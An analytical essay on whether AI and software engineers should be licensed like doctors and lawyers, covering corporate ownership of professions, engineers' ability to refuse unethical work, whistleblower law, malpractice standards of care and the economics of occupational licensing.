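Most American doctors now work for someone else. The Physicians Advocacy Institute's *PAI-Avalere Health Report on Physician Employment Trends and Practice Acquisitions* found that 82 per cent did on 1 January 2026, with 59.7 per cent employed by hospitals and 22.3 per cent by other corporate owners such as insurers and private equity firms. Becker's ASC's *Only 1 in 5 physicians is independent* points out that the true figure may be lower, because the report may have counted some doctor-owned companies as corporate owners. The American Medical Association's *Physician Practice Benchmark Survey*, which uses a different measure, also shows a move away from independence, with the share of doctors in private practice falling from 60.1 per cent in 2012 to 42.2 per cent in 2024.

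Investors who can't legally run a medical practice often set up a management company that runs the practice's offices and collects fees from it, while doctors own the practice on paper. Private equity funds, which buy businesses to sell at a profit, have copied this structure in accounting, according to Mondaq's *Private equity investment in accounting firms*.

Almost every American jurisdiction requires licensed accountants to own most of a CPA firm, and at least 44 require any other owners to be individuals who work in the business. These figures come from *Alternative Practice Structures & Private Equity* (2025), a paper by NASBA, the association of state accountancy boards. To bring in outside investors under these rules, a firm splits in two. Accountants keep the part that does audits, while investors buy into the part that does tax and consulting work. The investors' part supplies the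 auditors with staff, computers and administration, and the two usually share a brand.

Crowe, the twelfth-largest American accounting firm, split this way in August 2026 when it sold a stake to the investment firm KKR (Bramwell, *Crowe Closes Private Equity Investment From KKR*, 2026). Bramwell's earlier article, *Crowe Locks Up Private Equity Capital From KKR* (2026), said KKR and its co-investors were reportedly taking a majority stake in a deal worth nearly $3 billion. By April 2026, private equity had taken ownership of about 24 of the 100 largest CPA firms, including at least 10 of the top 30 (Vien, *Accounting Enters Its Private Equity Flip Era*, 2026). A wider count, which includes firms that sold only part of their business, comes to more than half of the top 30 (CPA Practice Advisor, *Whether PE-Backed or Not, Building Client Relationships Must Remain a Priority*, 2026).

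EU rules require qualified auditors to own and control most of an audit firm, but investors are finding ways to buy into European firms too. Accountancy Europe's *Private equity investment in accountancy and audit sector in EU* (2026) reports that the United Kingdom accounts for over 40 per cent of private equity deals in European accountancy. The largest British investment so far is the private equity firm Cinven's 60 per cent stake in Grant Thornton's UK business. Malcolm Gomersall, who runs that business, argues that the extra scrutiny will improve audits, according to The Irish Times' *Grant Thornton's UK boss defends private equity ownership* (2026).

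Gomersall may be right, but Vien notes that investors usually plan to sell within three to five years. A weak audit can go undiscovered for longer than that. NASBA asks how auditors can resist pressure if the investors' company influences their pay and performance reviews. The American accountants' institute proposed new independence rules in December 2025. Its ethics committee was still discussing a second draft in August 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PEEC to continue discussions on alternative practice structures*.

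Law has changed least. Arizona abolished its version of Rule 5.4 in 2021 and has since licensed more than 100 legal businesses that are allowed to have outside owners, including, in February 2025, an arm of KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms. The *Future of Lawyering Subcommittee's Report* (2024) from APRL, an association of legal-ethics lawyers, supports loosening the model rule and argues that lawyers can stay independent when non-lawyers are involved. England's experience with outside owners gives this argument some support.

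The Physicians Advocacy Institute's *Corporate Ownership Is Transforming How Physicians Experience Medical Practice* describes a survey of more than 1,000 employed American doctors. Forty-seven per cent frequently felt pressure to put the number of patients they saw ahead of the best care, and 59 per cent felt pressure to keep patients within their employer's system. Yet 89 per cent were satisfied with the quality of care they gave.

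The institute campaigns for doctors and surveyed no independent doctors for comparison. Doctors who own their practices also earn more by seeing more patients. *Physician Experiences in Health System-Owned Practices and Independent Practices* compared employed and independent doctors, using interviews with 30 primary care doctors in 2024. The employed doctors had less control over schedules and operations but more financial and legal protection. Employment therefore doesn't reduce every kind of independence. A doctor with a steady salary may find it easier to turn down unnecessary work.

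### An engineer who refuses

Strümke and colleagues give the example of a company developing a tool to help employers choose whom to hire. Its developers discover that the tool discriminates against minorities, and that fixing it may make it perform worse. They tell their managers, who don't care and threaten to replace them. Strümke and colleagues based the example on conversations with developers who had approached them at conferences, often to ask whether they should risk their jobs over such a problem.

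An employed engineer who refuses a task has little leverage. Most American employees work "at will", so an employer may dismiss them for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. British employees can challenge an unfair dismissal after a qualifying period, but refusing a lawful and reasonable instruction can be a fair reason for dismissal. Since anyone may write software, the employer can also give the task to any other programmer, and a large team may already have one available.

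Hiring ethicists does not solve this, because they are employees too. Strümke and colleagues cite Google's removal of two leaders of its AI ethics team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, after disputes that began in 2020 over a research paper. Google, however, said Gebru had resigned.

### What whistleblower laws protect

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report wrongdoing, and only some protect people who refuse to take part in it. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. British law protects workers who reasonably believe that the information they disclose shows a crime or a danger to health and safety, and that disclosing it is in the public interest.

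California and New York go further by protecting some refusals. In California, an employer may not punish an employee for refusing to do something that would break the law. New York also protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that they reasonably believe poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. An engineer who refused to finish the hiring tool might be protected in either state if the tool broke discrimination law. An engineer who objected to a legal video app because it kept some teenagers up too late would not be protected in California, and would struggle to show a specific enough danger in New York.

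In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the AI risks that worried them were not yet regulated. OpenAI had also made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. It abandoned this practice in May 2024, after journalists exposed it.

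California responded with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models may not punish employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. But the Act protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. The largest of these developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, a threshold far above the harm a biased hiring tool would cause.

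The European Union's AI Act extends existing EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect AI workers who report security flaws or dangers to public safety. All these measures would help an engineer warn people about a product, but most would not help the engineer refuse to build it.

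### Refusal as a social dilemma

Strümke and colleagues describe the engineer's problem as a social dilemma, in which society would do best if everyone behaved a certain way, but each person who behaves that way loses too much by it. Society wants ethical products, the company wants profit, and the developer wants ethical products but wants a job more. If every developer refused to build a discriminatory tool, the company would have to fix it. A developer who refuses alone probably loses the job without stopping the tool from being built.

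One proposal would require everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI systems to hold a licence and follow a single code of conduct. National organisations would keep registers of developers and maintain the code, and anyone who broke it could lose their licence. An employer would gain little by dismissing a developer who refused to break the code, because any lawful replacement would have to follow it too.

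The numbers in the following example are invented. An engineer has to decide whether to finish the hiring tool. Losing the job would cost the engineer $60,000, and they would give up $20,000 to stop the tool. If the engineer refuses, the company looks for someone else to finish it. If it finds someone, it dismisses the engineer and sells the tool. Otherwise, it keeps the engineer and fixes the tool.

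Under a binding code, an engineer who finishes the tool also risks losing their licence. If the licence is worth $500,000 in future earnings and the chance of losing it is 5 per cent, the expected loss is $25,000.

| | No common code | Binding common code |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the company finds a willing replacement | 95% | 10% |
| Expected cost of refusing | $57,000 | $6,000 |
| Expected value of stopping the tool | $1,000 | $18,000 |
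| Expected loss avoided by protecting the licence | $0 | $25,000 |
| Engineer's best choice | Finish the tool | Refuse |

The engineer cares equally about discrimination in both columns. Most of the difference comes from the chance of being replaced, and the threat to the licence would not be enough on its own to make refusing worthwhile. If the company could still find a replacement 95 per cent of the time, refusing would cost $57,000 and gain only $26,000. With these numbers, the engineer should refuse only if the chance of replacement is below about 56 per cent.

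The weak point is the assumption that almost nobody else would do the work, since a company needs only one willing engineer. Suppose it asks five licensed engineers, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of deciding that the code of ethics permits the tool. The chance that at least one agrees is 67 per cent, so the first engineer would do better to finish it. Engineers could easily disagree about this under a code as general as ACM's. The licence would work better with a specific rule, such as a maximum difference in error rates between groups of applicants.

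Strümke and colleagues also think that a common code would help companies. A company that slows down to fix an ethical problem may lose business to one that doesn't, but if no company can find developers willing to cut corners, none loses business by fixing such problems. They acknowledge that they cannot test any of this in advance, that professional codes may have less effect than they hope, and that companies would also need direct regulation.

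### Whether a licence would let engineers dissent

Sharma makes a similar argument with more emphasis on malpractice. She writes that a hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean giving them substandard care. Likewise, if AI engineers decided that releasing very capable models for anyone to download was against the public interest, Meta could not force its engineers to do it. Employers would probably pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, which would give managers a reason not to ask for anything reckless. Sharma told Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*, that a licence would let engineers dissent from an order "without having to resign".

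American courts have given mixed answers on whether the law protects licensed professionals who dissent at work. Grace Pierce, a doctor at Ortho Pharmaceutical, objected to testing a children's drug that contained a lot of saccharin. The company took her off the project, and she resigned and sued. In 1980 New Jersey's highest court agreed that a professional code could sometimes protect an employee from dismissal, but it ruled against Pierce, partly because the Hippocratic oath did not clearly forbid the research.

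Gambro, which sold kidney dialysis equipment, dismissed its in-house lawyer, Roger Balla, after he said he would do whatever was necessary to stop the sale of faulty equipment. In 1991 the Illinois Supreme Court held that he could not sue for retaliation, reasoning that his professional rules already required him to report the danger. His licence therefore imposed this duty without protecting his job. Some other states do let in-house lawyers sue.

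Howard Wieder, a lawyer in New York, insisted that his firm report a colleague's misconduct, and the firm later dismissed him. In 1992 the state's highest court let him sue for breach of contract because a law firm and its lawyers implicitly agree to follow their profession's rules. That reasoning depends on the employer being a law firm. A software company run by people who are not engineers could say it had made no such agreement. If a legislature wanted licensed engineers to be able to refuse to break their profession's rules without losing their jobs, it would be safer to write that protection into the licensing law than to rely on the courts.

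Sharma also wants engineers to be able to refuse work collectively. In an interview published by Fordham University, she suggests that they might decline to build facial recognition for the police, or children's products that contain AI chatbots. Her article cites the medical profession's refusal to take part in executions as a precedent. But American states have continued to execute people by lethal injection, using other staff or doctors willing to ignore the profession's ethics. When North Carolina's medical board threatened to discipline doctors who took part, the state's highest court ruled in 2009 that the board could not punish them, because state law required a doctor to be present.

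Software work is also much easier to move abroad than medical treatment. Suppose the company in the example could use an overseas office where the licence did not apply, raising the chance of replacement to 70 per cent. Refusing would then cost $42,000 and gain $31,000, so the engineer would finish the tool. Sharma told Gosier that the United States would not slow AI development alone, partly because comparably powerful models were coming out of China. But a country could require a licensed engineer to approve any critical product sold there, wherever it is built. An American hospital can send scans abroad to be read overnight, but the doctor who gives the final reading generally needs a licence in the patient's state.

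AI agents raise the same problem even for a company with no overseas office. If one engineer refuses, a manager may be able to have agents write the code instead. Someone would still have to instruct the agents and approve their work, so the law could reserve those steps for licensed engineers. But a company that needs three engineers for a job that once took ten has fewer people who might refuse.

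An employer can also reward employees for complying. Radiology Business' *Loss of autonomy a top concern among physicians working for private equity* describes a survey of 1,000 employed doctors in which 70 per cent said their employers used incentives to get doctors to see more patients. An incentive is weaker than the order in Sharma's hospital example, but it can have a similar effect. A doctor who takes more time earns less, and no single appointment has to be short enough to count as malpractice. A software company could likewise promote the engineers who approve releases quickly, without ordering anyone to break the professional code.

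Even a well-protected engineer would have little say over what a company builds. A doctor may refuse to perform an operation, but the hospital decides whether to open a heart clinic or close its maternity ward. In the same survey, about two-thirds of doctors had little or no involvement in their employer's management policies. Engineers with the same protection could make a company fix the hiring tool, but they couldn't stop it from assigning them to the video app next.

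## Malpractice law and the professional standard of care

Sharma expects licensed AI engineers to refuse reckless orders partly because obeying could be *malpractice*. Malpractice is negligence by a member of a recognised profession, and courts judge it by that profession's own standards. So far, American courts have almost always refused to let anyone sue a programmer for malpractice. Customers can still sue for breach of contract and sometimes for ordinary negligence. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides how careful the programmer should have been, whereas in a malpractice case it has to accept the profession's view.

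### One failure under two standards

The ordinary standard is *reasonable care*. Jurors decide what a reasonable person would have done, and they may find that a whole industry's usual practice is careless. In *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*, published in Communications of the ACM, Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science, gives the example of a home inspector who followed the industry's standard checklist. A jury could still decide that the checklist was inadequate. Otherwise an industry could escape liability as long as all its members were equally careless.

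Doctors and lawyers have to meet a different standard, *customary care*. Jurors decide whether the defendant did what the profession accepts, and they usually need expert witnesses to tell them what that is. Jurors may not reject an accepted practice because they find it unreasonable. As Choi explains in *AI Malpractice* (2024), a doctor can defend a treatment that only a minority school of thought supports. English courts have used a similar rule for doctors since *Bolam* (1957), but since 1997 judges have been able to reject an accepted practice that has no logical basis.

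In a hypothetical case, a freelance programmer writes a program that a children's hospital uses to calculate drug doses from a patient's weight. A nurse weighs a boy at 44 pounds and types 44 into a box meant for kilograms. The boy weighs 20 kilograms, so he gets 2.2 times the right dose and suffers permanent kidney damage. The program rejects impossible weights, such as 400 kilograms, but it accepts 44 because that is a normal weight for an older child. Comparing the entry with the boy's last recorded weight would have caught the mistake, and the programmer could have added that check in a day. Experts for both sides in the resulting lawsuit agree that most developers of dosing software check only for impossible weights.

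The programmer could easily lose under reasonable care. The jury would hear what other developers do, but it could conclude that they are all careless, since people often confuse pounds with kilograms and the extra check is easy to add. The programmer should win under customary care, because the jury would have to accept the usual check as good enough.

A small change to the facts could reverse both verdicts. Suppose developers of dosing software normally have a second engineer review their code, but this programmer relied on automated tests instead, and a reviewer would have noticed the missing check. A jury applying the reasonable care standard might consider thorough automated testing a sensible substitute. Under the customary care standard, the programmer would lose unless some respected developers also rely on tests instead of review.

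For this reason, Choi calls it a fallacy that the professional standard is simply a higher one. It can be stricter or more lenient than the standard a jury would set, depending on what the profession demands.

### What else comes with professional status

Kaner (1996), in *Computer Malpractice*, takes the view that Choi rejects, and describes professional standards as much higher than ordinary ones. But Kaner, a lawyer and an expert on software testing, also lists other rules that apply to professionals, and most of these do help the person suing:

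- Professionals generally can't use a contract to limit what they owe for malpractice.
- The client may have longer to sue, and may be able to avoid a clause that sends disputes to arbitration.
- The client may have a better chance of winning punitive damages.
- Casual advice can lead to a claim. Kaner, as a lawyer, risks one by making a "dumb suggestion" to a stranger at a party.

The rule about contracts matters for software because suppliers often cap the damages they will pay. In a 1991 case that Kaner describes, a Wang Laboratories technician repairing a clinic's computer corrupted its last backup disk, and the clinic lost five years of medical and accounting records. Wang's contract limited the damages. The clinic could have escaped the limit by proving gross negligence, but the court ruled that it hadn't and let it continue only with a claim for ordinary negligence. If the law had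 treated computer repair as a profession, the limit would probably not have protected Wang.

Micah Musser's *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (2025) points out that developers generally don't have to compensate people for purely economic losses from bad code unless a contract says so. In 1999, for example, a federal court in Ohio rejected a negligence claim by a steel company that said its computer system did not work. The system had not caused physical injury or damage, so the company could rely only on its contract. A lawyer whose carelessness costs a client money has no such defence. Sharma adds that professionals can be liable to some people who never hired them, such as an investor who relies on a careless audit.

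In return, professionals are protected if they follow their profession's customary practice, and in many states a malpractice suit cannot go ahead until a member of the profession certifies that it has merit. Professional status would excuse the programmer in the invented case for omitting the check if other developers also omitted it. But if the programmer lost, a clause limiting damages to the price of the program would have no effect.

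### The 1992 case and its list of traits

In September 1985, Staten Island Hospital agreed to pay Hospital Computer Systems for custom software and management services. When the two later went to court, the hospital argued that computer consultants were professionals, like doctors and architects, so it could hold the company to a professional standard.

In *Hosp. Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hosp* (1992), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey disagreed. Judge Wolin wrote that a profession is not a business, and listed what distinguishes it:

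- extensive formal training
- a licence that people need before they can practise
- a code of ethics much stricter than the standards of the marketplace
- a system for disciplining members who break the code
- a duty to put social responsibility ahead of financial reward
- an obligation to behave honourably even outside work

The judge reasoned that clients trust professionals more than they trust ordinary businesses because of these ethical standards and licences. Computer consultants had neither, so the judge saw no good reason for clients to trust them in that way and considered contracts and ordinary negligence law enough protection.

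Software developers did badly on almost every item. Kaner quotes a legal treatise by L.J. Kutten observing that some people learned programming in graduate school, others learned it from a single book, and some of the best had very little formal training. Most programmers had not accepted any one code of ethics. A professional society could do no more than expel them, and no state required them to have a licence.

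The Texas licence and the national software examination came later, but demand for them was too low to change the result. A year before the examination ended, *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* (Tobey, 2018) cited it as a sign that the field was acquiring the traits courts look for.

### Courts that ruled otherwise

Almost every court that has considered the question has refused to recognise software developers as professionals. Communications of the ACM reports that every court has refused, which is a slight exaggeration. In 1986 an Indiana appeals court upheld a ruling against Data Processing Services, which had agreed to build a system for an oil company despite knowing that it lacked the skill. The court thought that writing software for a particular client was more like giving legal advice than selling soap.

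Three years later, a federal appeals court ruled against the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, which had helped a company called Diversified Graphics choose a computer system. The court held the firm's consultants to a professional standard taken from the firm's own guidelines. In 1992 a New York court considered a similar claim against the same firm, by then called Ernst & Young, and ruled that nobody could sue computer consultants for malpractice. In 2002 a Delaware court, applying Tennessee law, decided that such a claim was possible.

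The Diversified decision has had little influence. In *Superior Edge, Inc. v. Monsanto Company et al* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed Monsanto's claim of professional negligence against a software company. The court treated Diversified as a case about accountants, who were already a recognised profession. Tobey thinks this was a misreading, because the appeals court in Diversified had referred to the firm's expertise in computer systems, not accounting. Tobey seems right about the wording, but the Minnesota court also relied on Missouri law, which it was applying and which generally allows these claims only in fields where the state issues licences.

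Even the courts that allowed malpractice claims don't seem to have given programmers the protection that doctors have under customary care, where jurors cannot reject what skilled practitioners normally do. The Indiana court expected a programmer to have the skill of a well-informed member of the "trade or profession", and applied the same principle to building contractors. But jurors can also compare a programmer with other skilled programmers under reasonable care, so this requirement alone did not establish customary care.

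### Where the list came from

The list of traits comes from sociology. In the early twentieth century, sociologists tried to work out what separated the "gentlemanly" professions, such as medicine, law and the clergy, from more common occupations. They listed the traits that the established professions shared. Later sociologists objected that the list only described these professions and could not explain why a trait such as a licence mattered. They also objected that an occupation could qualify only by resembling the professions already recognised. One critic accused the earlier writers of becoming "the dupe of established professions".

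A court could reply that it needs a practical test rather than a theory, and that a licence is at least easy to check. But the list doesn't predict court decisions very well. The Ohio court that rejected the steel company's claim noted that Michigan courts had refused to allow malpractice suits against nurses and morticians. Both occupations require training and a licence.

The history of medicine also counts against the list. Choi argues that courts began holding doctors to customary care when medicine had little prestige and its education and ethics were still unsettled. One of the cases Sharma cites supports this. In 1876, six years before West Virginia passed its pioneering medical licence law, a Vermont court explained that a doctor who did what the average doctor would do was not liable for a bad result.

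Sharma instead concludes from this period that doctors lost the protection of customary care when the public stopped trusting them and regained it after raising their standards. Choi thinks courts defer to professionals because public trust would otherwise be too low, not as a reward for being trusted. The Vermont case doesn't settle this disagreement, but it shows that a court could apply customary care to doctors before licensing took its modern form.

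### Choi's alternative test

Choi (2020), in *Software as a Profession*, proposed that courts should look at the nature of the work and ignore the traits of the people who do it. In Choi's view, an occupation should have the customary care standard if:

1. bad outcomes are inevitable, even when practitioners are competent
2. the bad outcomes stem from uncertainty in the field, so experts can reasonably disagree about what to do
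3. the work is vital to society, even when it goes badly

Doctors meet all three conditions. They have to treat people who are likely to die, and they often disagree about how. Jurors who see only the result may blame the doctor for an unlucky choice. If that happened often, doctors might stop taking the hardest cases, which would harm the sickest patients most.

Electricians fail the test because they largely agree on how to work safely. When bad wiring starts a fire, it is usually clear which rule the electrician should have followed, so a jury can judge the work without deferring to other electricians. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law from 1965, would have extended the professional standard to skilled trades such as electricians, plumbers and pilots, but courts have mostly been reluctant to apply it beyond medicine and law.

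Choi argues that software developers are more like doctors. Any large program will have faults that careful testing misses, because nobody can test every path through it. A program with 60 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2⁶⁰ possible paths, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 36,500 years. However, a fault counts as a bad outcome here only if it hurts somebody, which is a real danger in hospital software but a remote one in most phone games.

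There is also good evidence of uncertainty. Choi cites research showing that much of what testers know rests on impressions, and that running every line of a program during testing is a poor guide to whether the tests will find its faults. Software that the American government had evaluated under a security standard called the Orange Book resisted attack no better than other software. But developers agree about some mistakes. Hardly any would defend storing customers' passwords without scrambling them, for example. A developer who did that would, like the careless electrician, lose under either standard.

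Only some software is vital. Hospitals, banks and power companies could not function without it, but society could do without most shopping apps. It is also hard to tell whether juries would frighten developers away from important work, as Choi fears they would frighten doctors. Companies have produced critical software for decades without a customary care standard, but contracts and the economic loss rule have protected them from many potential claims.

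Software therefore meets the test fairly well for complex systems that people depend on, but poorly in much of the rest of the field. Courts could still apply customary care to some decisions and not others. Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed Choi's work for Jotwell, notes that they already do this in healthcare, where a pharmacist who accidentally puts the wrong pills in a bottle may face the ordinary standard. She is more concerned about the test's vague wording. Judges would have to decide when uncertainty is "substantial" or a service "essential", and an early mistake would be hard to correct because each decision could become a precedent.

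Under Choi's test, disagreement among software engineers counts in favour of recognising them as a profession. Knight and Leveson treated the same disagreement as a reason not to license them, because an examination needs agreed answers. Both arguments can be right, since customary care allows for several acceptable answers and a multiple-choice question doesn't. But customary care still requires some agreement, because if developers disagreed about everything, an expert witness could defend almost any program and injured people would rarely win.

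### Recognition or a licence first

Choi thinks that courts should recognise software developers as professionals now, without waiting for stronger institutions. A code of ethics carries little weight in a negligence case. If jurors find a programmer's work unreasonable, following the code of ethics is no defence. But in a malpractice case, the profession's accepted practice decides the outcome, so a code that shaped normal practice would also shape the law. ACM has long hoped that a better code would help programmers win recognition as professionals. In Communications of the ACM, Choi calls this "exactly backward", because recognition is what would make the code matter.

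The argument is limited, as Choi partly concedes, because courts would enforce a code only as far as it reflected what developers actually do. Kaner examines the software engineers' code clause by clause and finds that companies routinely break it. For instance, they ship products with hundreds or thousands of known defects despite the clause on testing. If that is the custom, a defendant could use customary care to excuse the defects despite the code. Recognition might make engineers more interested in improving and following the code, but it wouldn't turn the existing text into law.

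Sharma wants recognition too, but predicts that courts will refuse it until engineers have a formal licence that depends on following mandatory standards. The 1992 decision and the 2014 Monsanto decision both support this prediction. It seems more likely than judges adopting Choi's test unprompted, since most have followed earlier rulings for decades. The prediction doesn't show that the judges are right, and the Vermont case suggests that they could rule differently. The example of Michigan's nurses suggests that a licence might not be enough. A legislature that wanted engineers to be judged by customary care would do better to say so in the licensing law.

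Sharma also thinks that changing the standard of care would achieve little by itself. Many people harmed by AI never find out, or cannot prove what went wrong. A professional board could investigate complaints that would fail in court, and it could require engineers to document their decisions, much as doctors keep notes on their patients. Those records would make it easier to prove that a particular decision caused the harm.

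### Why AI developers are a harder case

Choi is less sure that the people who build AI models should count as professionals. To train a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, an engineer chooses its structure, a learning method and settings such as how much the model adjusts after each batch of examples. The model then learns patterns from the data, which nobody writes in by hand. Engineers find many of the right settings by trial and error, which favours customary care.

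But there are two reasons to expect more agreement about AI models than about ordinary software. Engineers usually pick from a fairly short list of options that have worked before, and they can measure how well a model does on examples kept out of its training. A model tends to treat similar cases similarly, so engineers can use a sample of cases to estimate how it will do on others. An ordinary program can handle a million cases correctly and fail on the next for an arbitrary reason. Choi admits that models often do worse in real use than in tests, and thinks AI work still involves enough guesswork to lean towards the professional standard. If experts come to agree on what good work looks like, though, juries could judge AI work by reasonable care, as they do an electrician's.

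Choi also doubts that society needs AI enough. In 2024 most AI services were improvements to existing ones, and Choi thought people could manage without them. Early aviation was similar. In 1938 an earlier *Restatement* classed flying as "ultrahazardous" because aircraft were hard to control, crashes did serious harm, and flying was not yet common or essential. Aircraft operators therefore faced *strict liability*, so they had to pay for the damage they caused even if they had been careful. Choi recommends the same for AI until it becomes essential, and asks why society should let AI developers govern themselves when some of the field's leading figures have warned that AI could threaten human existence.

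The claim that people can manage without AI quickly became outdated, especially in programming. But Choi distinguishes vital services from merely profitable ones, and wide use doesn't prove that a service is vital. A developer whose AI reads scans for a hospital with too few radiologists would have a stronger claim to be judged by the standard of customary care than one whose AI writes advertisements.

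Sharma reads Choi as objecting that AI engineering is too new and lacks agreed standards. She sees this as a reason to make it a profession. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and no profession's standards are complete. Even basic standards would rule out the worst practices, and a profession could improve them over time.

Sharma's reply answers the point about newness but reverses part of Choi's argument. On Choi's test, a lack of agreement is a reason to grant customary care, and Choi worries that AI experts may come to agree so much that they don't need it. Sharma's reply also supports setting standards better than it supports deferring to whatever engineers do in the meantime.

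Crootof uses OpenAI to show the danger of courts deferring too early. In March 2023 OpenAI published a list of ways people might misuse its technology and described how it had tried to prevent them. Under a reasonable care standard, a jury could decide that those attempts were inadequate, or that OpenAI should not have released ChatGPT so widely. Under a customary care standard, OpenAI could argue that it had done more than most similar companies, and might owe nothing. Sharma's plan would reduce this danger if a licensing board set demanding standards before courts began to defer to them.

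### What the 2002 task force feared

Knight and Leveson's task force on safety-critical software saw malpractice suits as a reason not to license software engineers. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* warned that courts would start to accept such suits once engineers had licences. Engineers would then need insurance, which in some professions cost as much as $50,000 a year even for people with a good record. Kaner, who served on the task force, predicted elsewhere that licensing would "lead to one thing: malpractice liability".

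The task force also worried that courts and insurers might eventually have more influence than engineers over what counts as good software engineering. If a jury found a practice negligent, insurers would advise engineers against it and offer lower premiums to those who avoided it. An engineer might then have to choose between the practice that was easiest to defend in court and the one that made the software safest.

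Choi argues that the fear about juries is largely misplaced. Jurors applying customary care are not allowed to impose their own idea of good engineering, so they would have less power over engineers than they already have in ordinary negligence cases. In 1984, for example, a federal court in Ohio let a company sue the computer maker Sperry for ordinary negligence after Sperry recommended a system that the plaintiff said no reasonable person would have chosen. The court saw no reason to expect less of the computer industry than of plumbers and blacksmiths.

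However, customary care is less secure than this suggests. In footnotes to *AI Malpractice*, Choi cites a legal scholar who found that courts were gradually ceasing to defer to medical custom, and mentions that courts have "deprofessionalized" some architects and engineers by overruling their experts. Licensed software engineers would have more in common with those engineers than with doctors. Where customs are unclear, as they often are in software, each side's experts will describe different ones and the jury will have to choose. The task force had this in mind when it warned against leaving such questions to courts before the profession had very clear standards.

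Customary care also doesn't restrain insurers, who can charge what they like for practices that a court would accept. Sharma, who is much keener on malpractice law than the task force was, says that insurers came to control standards of care in medicine, and wants the federal government to stop them from doing the same to AI engineers. Insurers' influence can also be good. A discount for having a second engineer review dosing software would probably make hospitals safer, though demanding so much paperwork that engineers had less time for testing might make them less safe.

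The cost of insurance would fall unevenly. Kaner notes that people rarely sue individual programmers who work for a company. The freelancer who wrote the dosing program would have to buy their own insurance or leave that kind of work to larger firms.

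## What licensing costs in barriers to entry, and what it buys

Engineers would have to qualify for a licence and might then pay for insurance throughout their careers. Qualifying takes money and often years of study, so some capable people would never start. Having fewer engineers usually raises prices. In return, buyers and the public might get better software. Economists have measured this trade-off in occupations from midwifery to accountancy, and the results vary a good deal.

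### Why a licence might help or hurt

The idea that buyers' ignorance justifies licensing builds on George Akerlof's 1970 article "The Market for 'Lemons'", which explained how bad used cars can drive good ones off the market.

The same could happen with freelance programmers. Suppose half of them are careful and half careless. A careful program costs $10,000 to write and is worth $12,000 to the client, while a careless one costs $4,000 and is worth $5,000. Clients can't tell which they will get, so they won't pay more than the average value, $8,500. Careful programmers would lose at least $1,500 on every job, so they leave or stop being careful. Clients end up with careless programs, even though many would have paid $11,000 for a careful one.

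In a 1979 article, Hayne Leland showed that a minimum standard can solve this problem by keeping out the worst sellers. It does the most good where buyers care a great deal about quality, better work costs little more to provide, and few people want a cheap, poor version. Buyers of software that calculates drug doses clearly care a great deal about quality, and few of them want a cheap, poor version. Neither is true of a bakery's website, because the baker may be happy with a basic site that a student built for $300.

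Milton Friedman thought licences mostly served to restrict supply. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), he pointed out that it was usually practitioners who asked for licensing laws, rather than the customers whom bad practitioners had supposedly cheated. He preferred certification, even for doctors. He saw a better argument for licences where bad work harms people other than the customer, as when an incompetent doctor starts an epidemic.

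Both theories can explain why licensed workers earn more. As Blair and Chung (2017) describe the debate, economists in Friedman's tradition attribute the extra pay to scarcity, while those in Leland's attribute it to better workers. Pay alone therefore can't show which theory is right, so researchers also need to know whether customers get better work, or at least whether they are willing to pay more for it.

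### Comparing states that disagree

Many American occupations require a licence in some states but not in others. Electricians, for example, need one in Arizona but not in New Mexico, and *The (negative) value of a job license* (Clement, 2020) reports that opticians who fit glasses need one in only 21 states.

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, used these differences to estimate what licensing does. Since 2015, a large government survey has asked American workers whether they hold a licence. Kleiner and Soltas calculated the share of licensed workers for each occupation in each state. They then checked whether an occupation had unusual pay or employment in the states that licensed it more heavily, after allowing for typical levels in that occupation and in that state. They estimated that going from no licensed workers to all licensed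 workers would:

- raise hourly wages by 15 per cent
- raise each worker's weekly hours by 3 per cent
- reduce the number of workers by 29 per cent
- add about 0.4 years to the average worker's education

Customers pay more under licensing but may also get better work. Kleiner and Soltas found that, on average, customers' greater willingness to pay offset about 80 per cent of the price increase. For example, if licensing raises the price of a repair by $10 and customers value a licensed worker's repair $8 more, they lose $2 on each repair.

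Workers also lose on average, because they have to spend time and money on training before they can earn the higher pay. The extra wages made up for only about 60 per cent of that time and money. Established workers whom the law exempts from the training still get the higher pay, which helps to explain why they tend to support licensing.

Kleiner and Soltas estimated that licensing destroyed an average of 12 per cent of an occupation's surplus, the total benefit that workers and customers get from trading with each other. Workers bore about 70 per cent of the loss and customers bore the rest.

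These estimates are uncertain. The total loss ranged from about 8 to 22 per cent, depending on what Kleiner and Soltas assumed about how easily workers change occupations and how customers respond to prices. Customers' share of that loss was too small to distinguish statistically from zero. When they compared only similar occupations within a state, the fall in employment shrank to about 8 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. The method also assumes that it is more or less arbitrary which states license an occupation, but a state might license electricians because it has had more fires.

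The average also covers only occupations that some states license and others don't. It leaves out doctors, because every state licenses them and there is no state without licensing to compare. Kleiner and Soltas noticed that customers valued licensing more in occupations that more states licensed. Extending this trend, they estimated that a licence would raise what customers were willing to pay by about 50 per cent in occupations that every state licenses, enough to make licensing worthwhile, but would add nothing on average in occupations that no state licenses.

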